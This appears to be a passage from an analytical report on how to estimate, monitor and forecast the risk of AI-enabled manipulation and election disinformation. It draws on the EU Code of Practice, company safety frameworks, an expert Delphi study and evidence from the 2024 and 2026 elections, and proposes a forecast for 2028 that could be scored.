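Such estimates matter more now that regulators ask for them. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them a way to show that they comply. For the most capable models, the Code lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. The last covers manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, so manipulating voters in a national election or a dozen board members could qualify.

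artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises what a company that signs the Code has to do about each systemic risk:

- Write scenarios of how the harm could come about, and model the risk on the basis of them.
- Estimate the probability and severity of the harm.
- Define measurable levels of risk, and forecast when its models will pass the highest level they have reached so far.
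- Decide before release whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin for errors in the assessment.
- Monitor the model's effects after release, and report serious incidents.

The European Commission's powers to enforce these rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules themselves took effect.

The Code allows an estimate to be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, so a company could run the six-step procedure or place manipulation in the "moderate" box of a risk matrix. This flexibility is reasonable where nobody can defend a number, but an estimate like "moderate" is nearly impossible to check because no later event could show that it was wrong. The Code's signatories were still discussing both forecasting and manipulation in March 2026.

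The choice of risk levels may matter more than the form of the estimate. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company may base them on a model's capabilities, its propensities or a calculation of risk. A level based on propensity would be easy to test, since a company could count manipulative cues automatically. But experiments by Akbulut and colleagues with two versions of Gemini 3 Pro suggest that a model could stay below that level while persuading people just as effectively as one above it.

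### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google DeepMind added manipulation

Companies also have their own policies for severe risks, and in 2025 two of the largest changed theirs in opposite directions. OpenAI used to rate each major model for persuasion risk. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* criticises OpenAI for basing its o1 model's "medium" rating mainly on how persuasive people thought the model's messages were, because such impressions rarely match the messages' actual effect on opinion.

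In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories that its Preparedness Framework tracks. Under the new version, a tracked risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Its threat reports come from those investigations.

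That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a critical capability level, an ability that could lead to severe harm without extra safeguards. The level covered models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. The company said the addition resulted from its research on how generative AI manipulates people, which includes the work of El-Sayed and colleagues.

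The two companies disagreed more about the purpose of a threshold than about the evidence. A test before release adds little if persuasion does its damage gradually and mainly through campaigns that investigators can find and stop, but investigation would come too late if a model could shift many people's decisions in a crisis. Experiments since then support parts of both positions. The capability is measurable and fairly large, since conversations can move opinion by more than ten points, but the effect fades and most people never start the conversation.

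Both companies signed the EU Code, so even after OpenAI's change they have to assess harmful manipulation for their most capable models in Europe, whatever their own frameworks track.

### When monitoring can replace an estimate

Two careful groups can differ tenfold in their estimates for a well-studied kind of cyberattack, which is one argument for spending money on detecting manipulation instead of estimating its risk. Monitoring works without knowing in advance how likely an attack is, and it responds to what adversaries do, including tactics that no modeller thought of. For example, Microsoft switched off the AI summaries that had repeated propaganda in NPR's test, and it didn't need a probability estimate to do so.

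The objection is that monitoring acts only after the harm has begun. How serious this is depends on how fast the harm arrives:

**share of harm prevented = share still to come at detection × share of that which the response stops**

Suppose that a response always stops 80% of the remaining harm, and that harm builds up evenly over a campaign. If investigators find a network of fake news sites on day 20 of what would be a 100-day campaign, 80% of the harm is still to come, so the response prevents 64% of the total. The same response prevents 40% of the harm from a fake recording released two days before an election and exposed after one day, and none of the harm from a bank transfer that nobody questions until the money has gone.

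Detection is often slower than this. The Iranian operation behind "Ervin B. Hoskins" had been placing articles for about fifteen months when OpenAI exposed it. Text that has entered a model's training data stays there until the developer replaces the model. The detector by Tian and Rizoiu shows that with faster detection, the platform wrongly accuses more ordinary users.

Monitoring also does not remove the need for estimates, since someone has to decide how many investigators to hire and where they should look. But a very rough estimate is often enough for such decisions. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and would halve the harm. It pays for itself if the expected harm is above $2 million a year. An estimate of $5 million to $50 million is a vague forecast, but it is enough to justify the safeguard because the whole range is above $2 million. If the estimate were $0.5 million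 to $5 million, the range would still be tenfold, but it would include the threshold, so the modeller couldn't tell whether the safeguard was worth buying. Modellers should therefore check whether a range includes the threshold before spending months narrowing it.

The case for estimating risk before release is strongest when a company plans to publish a model for anyone to download. The company cannot see what adversaries do with their copies, and it cannot take the copies back even if platforms later catch some of the manipulation campaigns.

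## Expert forecasts and how they compare with events

When modellers have no measured success rate for influence operations, they usually have to ask specialists for an estimate. Specialists also issued public warnings before the 2024 and 2026 elections, so some of their expectations can be compared with what happened.

### What 272 experts expect by 2030

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. The 272 experts rated risks from the 24 subdomains of the MIT risk repository, each rating only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. In later rounds they saw the group's ratings and other experts' anonymous reasons, and could revise their own answers.

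The experts estimated the risks under two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they take practical, cost-effective steps. Under business as usual, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. False information ranked among the five most severe.

Three of the study's 24 risks are closest to manipulation. The listed limits follow from its rankings and its findings about all 24 risks.

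| | False or misleading information | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently | Deliberate campaigns, spying and censorship | Deliberate deception for personal gain |
| Mean severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | At most 3.44 | At most 3.44 |
| Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 12.8% | Above 5% | Above 5% |
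| Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations | 5% to 10% | 5% to 10% | 5% to 10% |
| Experts naming it among their top three concerns | At most 21.6% | 22.1% | At most 21.6% |

The definition covers only inadvertent falsehoods, so the 12.8% is not a forecast of what adversaries will do. Some experts seem to have ignored this restriction. One justified a rating for false information by citing scams, and another cited governments that use falsehoods to stay in power. When all the experts chose their top concerns from the full list, deliberate influence came third.

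### Belief, and a scale that mixes deaths with dollars

Saeri and colleagues caution that their percentages summarise experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. They chose specialists in AI risk over forecasters with a track record because rating 24 technical risks takes specialist knowledge. But specialists often consider extreme outcomes much more likely than skilled general forecasters do. People who agree to take a survey about AI risk may also be more worried about it than their colleagues.

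The 95% confidence interval for the 12.8% figure runs from 8.9% to 18.1%. It shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. If most experts in the field share a mistake, the interval can be narrow and still miss the true probability.

It would also be a mistake to combine the 18 risks as if they were independent, because the researchers expect the outcomes to be correlated. If each risk had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if they were independent, but 10% if they always occurred together. The panel did not estimate this combined probability.

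The severity scale causes further trouble. It has ten columns for different kinds of harm, three of which appear here in shortened form:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities, limited misinformation |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
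| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

On this scale, interference in a national election is "minor", the same level as a loss of $10,000 to $1 million. The $25 million fraud against Arup ranks higher, as "substantial". But a separate column, for malicious content, lists nationwide disinformation as an example of "severe" harm, so two experts following the instructions could place the same campaign two levels apart. The researchers acknowledge that the levels may not match across columns. They suggest, for example, that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

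Even the dollar column is ambiguous. One expert treated $20 billion a year as catastrophic, presumably by spreading $100 billion over five years, and argued that scams worldwide already cost far more. On that reading, catastrophic fraud is close to certain. An expert who counted only the losses that AI adds, or only a single enormous event, might reasonably say 2%. Averaging the two answers gives 51%, which is not a sound estimate under either interpretation. For a different risk, another panellist asked whether to measure total harm or the difference from a world without AI.

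Nobody can score these forecasts before September 2030. Even then, scoring will be difficult because the study did not define "pragmatic mitigations", and people may disagree about which scenario took place.

### The flood that experts expected in 2024

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, ahead of extreme weather and war. The ranking came from a survey of 1,490 experts, about half of whom also put AI-generated misinformation among the most likely causes of a global crisis in 2024.

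The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) says that people expected 2024 to be the "first AI election", and that experts warned of a flood of deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud. American intelligence officials were more restrained, saying in September 2024 that AI was speeding up foreign influence operations but had not yet revolutionised them.

Researchers who counted cases of AI-generated election disinformation in 2024 found few. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, identified 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. After the US election, it reported no evidence that such material had measurably changed the result. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the political,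 election and social misinformation its fact-checking partners identified around major elections.

In an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes that the magazine *WIRED* had collected. They found no intention to deceive in half of them. Journalists in Venezuela, for instance, had used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from the government. For the deceptive half, they estimated the cost of making similar content without AI and concluded that an adversary could have made it cheaply with actors or ordinary editing software. AI therefore provided little uplift in these cases.

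Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study misinformation, reviewed the wider evidence in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) and found that the predicted upheaval had not happened. In October 2023, they and Hugo Mercier had argued that such fears were overblown because misinformation is already plentiful and limited demand for it restricts its spread. Their view held up well in 2024, although "overblown", like "most severe", is hard to score against events.

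These counts are incomplete because fact-checkers review only a small share of posts and often cannot tell whether a model wrote the text. Meta also has an interest in reporting a low figure. Viral cases and press collections leave out private messages. The counts are good evidence against a visible flood of fakes, but they could not have revealed a shift of a few thousand votes.

The predictions contained at least three claims. The first, that adversaries would use AI, was correct, as the fake Biden calls had shown by January. The second, that fakes would flood the campaign, was wrong for the elections researchers examined. The third, that fakes would change results, has no good evidence behind it, although the Romanian case is still in dispute. The World Economic Forum's ranking cannot be scored against any of these claims, because a risk can rank first whether people think it has a 5%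 or a 95% chance of happening.

### The 2026 midterms: more AI, no visible upset

The warnings before the US midterms were at least as strong. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported in September that experts feared voters would doubt real material as well as believe fakes. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes an article in *The Atlantic* that called the results of chatbot safety tests "ominous" after several chatbots made fake evidence of election fraud. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, described weakening cooperation among the federal government, the states and industry. Eleven days before the vote, Ahmed urged voters and technology companies to act quickly.

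Most of this evidence was about what the tools could do. A chatbot that will generate a fake picture of someone stuffing a ballot box makes an attack easier, but testing whether it will do so does not estimate how many people will see the picture or believe it.

Campaigns did use much more AI than before. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 advertisements made or enhanced with AI by May 2026. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports at least 164 by 4 September, with spending of just under $80 million. In October the count reached 220, and spending passed $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026).

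Some of this 2,740-fold increase may come from closer searching, and the press reports, AI disclaimers and visual signs of AI that the project looked for may have been easier to find in 2026. But this cannot plausibly explain most of the growth. Even if the project had found only 1% of AI advertising in 2024, the true figure for that year would have been $5 million, and the 2026 figure would still be 27 times higher. The 2026 figure is also too low. In Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, co-director Michael Franz explains that the count misses less obvious uses because many states and the federal government do not require AI labels.

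The $137 million is a poor measure of manipulation, though. It is mainly what campaigns paid to show the advertisements, at an average of about $620,000 each, and without AI they might have spent much of it on conventional advertisements. The total also combines deepfakes of opponents with advertisements that used AI for harmless editing. It covers openly purchased advertisements, so it is weak evidence about covert operations such as the one that targeted James Talarico.

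Javaid (2026) was published after the vote under the headline *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Republican strategists, whose party had lost heavily, said that campaigns were still learning to use AI. The losses are weak evidence that the advertisements failed. Most of the AI advertising the project had found by September favoured Republicans, but it was a bad year for the party, which might have lost by more or by less without the advertisements. They could realistically have lost the party votes, because Democrats campaigned against the use of AI itself, as Shuham (2026) describes in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*. One of Talarico's own advertisements carried the line "Made by humans, not AI."

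*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the election. This low use limited the damage that a corrupted chatbot could do in 2026. Kevin Greene of Princeton found that chatbots' answers about voter eligibility and when, where and how to vote were mostly 92% to 95% accurate, but less accurate in Spanish.

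But 8% understates people's exposure to AI answers. Xinhua reports that about two in five voters in a survey by a political consultants' foundation had received election details through an AI summary in a search engine. People see these summaries without choosing to consult a chatbot. In NPR's test of foreign propaganda, the summaries also failed more often than the chatbots. A forecaster who tracked only chatbot use would have missed this larger audience.

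### Four explanations for a quiet election

When a feared event does not arrive, the forecast may have been wrong, the warning may have prevented the event, the harm may have gone unmeasured, or it may still be to come. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast was wrong | Few people believe fakes even where defences are weak | Surveys within days of each major fake, over many elections |
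| The warning worked | More harm where people ignored the warning | Comparisons of platforms or states that adopted safeguards at different times |
| The harm went unmeasured | Changed beliefs or lower trust among exposed people | Logs of AI answers, and repeated surveys of trust in real recordings |
| The harm is still to come | Success rates that are low but rising | The same experiments and audits every year, with a deadline |

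A single election in which AI fakes are not known to have decided the result is weak evidence against a forecast, because an event with a 10% chance fails to happen nine times in ten. Many such elections are stronger evidence. If AI fakes had a 10% chance of deciding any given election, the chance of seeing no such case in 60 independent elections would be 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. But this assumes that investigators would recognise every case. If they recognised only one in five, the chance of seeing none would be 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%, which is too high to rule out the forecast. Better measurement is therefore needed even to show that a forecast was too alarming.

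Some evidence from 2024 supports the idea that the warnings worked. Meta said its image generator rejected about 590,000 requests for pictures of the leading American candidates in the month before election day. That shows a safeguard in use, but nobody knows how many requests were malicious or how many users turned to another tool.

The 2026 midterms count somewhat against the explanation that federal warnings and chatbot refusals prevented a disaster in 2024. By 2026, federal agencies had stopped issuing public warnings, cooperation had weakened, and chatbots were still making fake election images, so the midterms should have gone worse if that explanation were right. Other defences may have compensated, including fact-checkers, private investigators and voters who had become more suspicious. Two elections are too few to separate these effects.

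Walker reported a fear that people would stop believing real recordings, and this is the harm that could most plausibly have gone unmeasured. Counts of viral fakes don't measure it, but a survey could, by showing voters a mix of real and fake clips every few months. Suppose belief in the real clips fell from 80% to 65% while belief in the fakes stayed at 30%. Voters would be no easier to fool with fakes, but the liar's dividend would have grown. Researchers would have to start the survey well before an election, since they cannot measure past trust afterwards.

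AI advertising is growing, so it is reasonable to expect larger effects. Javaid (2026) reports in *Postmortem of AI ads* that data AI companies gathered in this cycle will help them aim future advertisements at very narrow audiences. The persuasion experiments give reason to doubt that this will matter much, because personal details added less than one point to a chatbot's effect.

A prediction of future harm needs a deadline, because without one no result could count against it. Suppose a forecaster began with a 50% probability that AI fakes would decide a US national election between 2024 and 2032, with each of the five election years equally likely to be the first. After two elections without a case, 30 of those 50 percentage points remain, along with the 50 points for no case by the end of 2032. The probability should fall to 30/80, or 37.5%, assuming that someone would have noticed a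 case.

The flood of deepfakes predicted for 2024 did not happen that year. Predictions of widespread AI use in campaigns were early, but the midterms have borne them out. There is too little data to tell whether forecasters were right about lost trust and corrupted AI answers.

### Should such probabilities guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They reason that a probability can come from the record of similar past events, a well-tested theory or personal judgement. Extinction from AI has no such record or theory, so forecasters must rely on judgement, and expressing that judgement as a number makes it look more precise than it is. They add that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on estimates that reasonable people can reject.

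They also argue that nobody can measure skill at forecasting very rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance each year and another gives it 0.1%, a tenfold difference. If ten years pass without the event, the first forecaster will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%, so the result barely favours the second.

This objection applies to some manipulation harms more than others. Payment fraud has a record of past losses, and a forecast that repeated the previous year's total came within 7% of reported losses in 2023 and 2024. Catastrophic influence campaigns have no such record and no tested theory, so estimates of their probability are open to the same criticism as estimates of the probability of extinction.

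A footnote in the Delphi study calls 10% a descriptive reference level, not an objective threshold. This is hard to reconcile with the study's discussion section, which says that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's public summary, uses this comparison to call for substantial mitigations. But those frameworks cover hazards such as dam failures, for which engineers have records and physical models. Applying their limits to a panel's beliefs gives those beliefs more weight than the researchers' own caveat supports.

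Defenders of numerical estimates reply that every government decision implies a probability, and that stating it at least lets critics challenge it. Suppose a rule would cost $2 billion a year and halve the expected harm from a possible $100 billion catastrophe. The rule pays for itself if the yearly probability of the catastrophe is above 2 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 4%. A legislature that rejects the rule because of its cost is acting as if the probability were below 4%, even if no one mentions a number.

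The arithmetic in the reply is correct, but it does not improve the estimates. A legislature may also reject a rule for reasons unrelated to probability, such as freedom of speech. And a decision implies only that the probability is below 4%, which is much weaker than claiming to know that it is 2.7%.

This suggests a modest use for expert figures, which is to check whether a decision stays the same across a range of estimates. Spread evenly over five years, the panel's 12.8% is about 2.7% a year, with a confidence interval of about 1.8% to 3.9%. If every catastrophe cost $100 billion, the whole interval would be below the 4% threshold. A sceptic whose estimate was ten times lower would also reject the rule, so the two sides would not need to resolve their disagreement. If the rule cost only $500 million, the threshold would fall to 1%. Only the panel's figure would then support the rule,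 so the choice would depend on estimates that nobody has been able to test.

### A prediction that someone could score

The headline in The Fulcrum stated that AI disinformation "could be one of the biggest threats" to the 2026 midterms. No result could have contradicted this. "Could be" allows for any outcome, "one of the biggest" has no fixed meaning, and a threat can be real without doing any damage. A version for the next presidential election might read:

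**There is a 20% chance that, between 1 September and 6 November 2028, an AI-generated image, recording or video will spread a false claim about a US presidential candidate that at least 5% of registered voters believe.**

The 20% is only an illustration. The forecaster would also have to publish rules for deciding the outcome:

1. The item counts as AI-generated if at least two of three fact-checking organisations, named in advance, reach that conclusion by 31 January 2029.
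2. A polling company surveys at least 2,000 randomly chosen registered voters within a week of the item's appearance. It asks about the false claim and about a similar claim that the pollsters have invented.
3. The share who believe the invented claim is subtracted from the share who believe the real rumour. If 13% believe the rumour and 8% the invented claim, the result is 5%.
4. If nobody runs a survey for a widely shared item, and no other item meets the test, the forecast is void.

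The third rule is necessary because some people will agree with almost any accusation against a politician they dislike. It does not remove sampling error, which would be roughly two percentage points either way, so a result close to 5% could fall on the wrong side of that threshold by chance. The forecast covers only belief because the judges could not observe whether votes had changed.

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.64 if it does. A forecast of 60% scores 0.36 if the event does not happen and 0.16 if it does. One election cannot show which forecaster is better calibrated, but asking the same question about every competitive race for senator or governor would give dozens of results in one year.

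When adversaries can read a forecasting question, a survey is also harder to manipulate than a count of views. Anyone who wanted the question to resolve to the alarming answer, or had bet on it, could buy a million artificial views, but making 5% of registered voters believe a falsehood is much harder.
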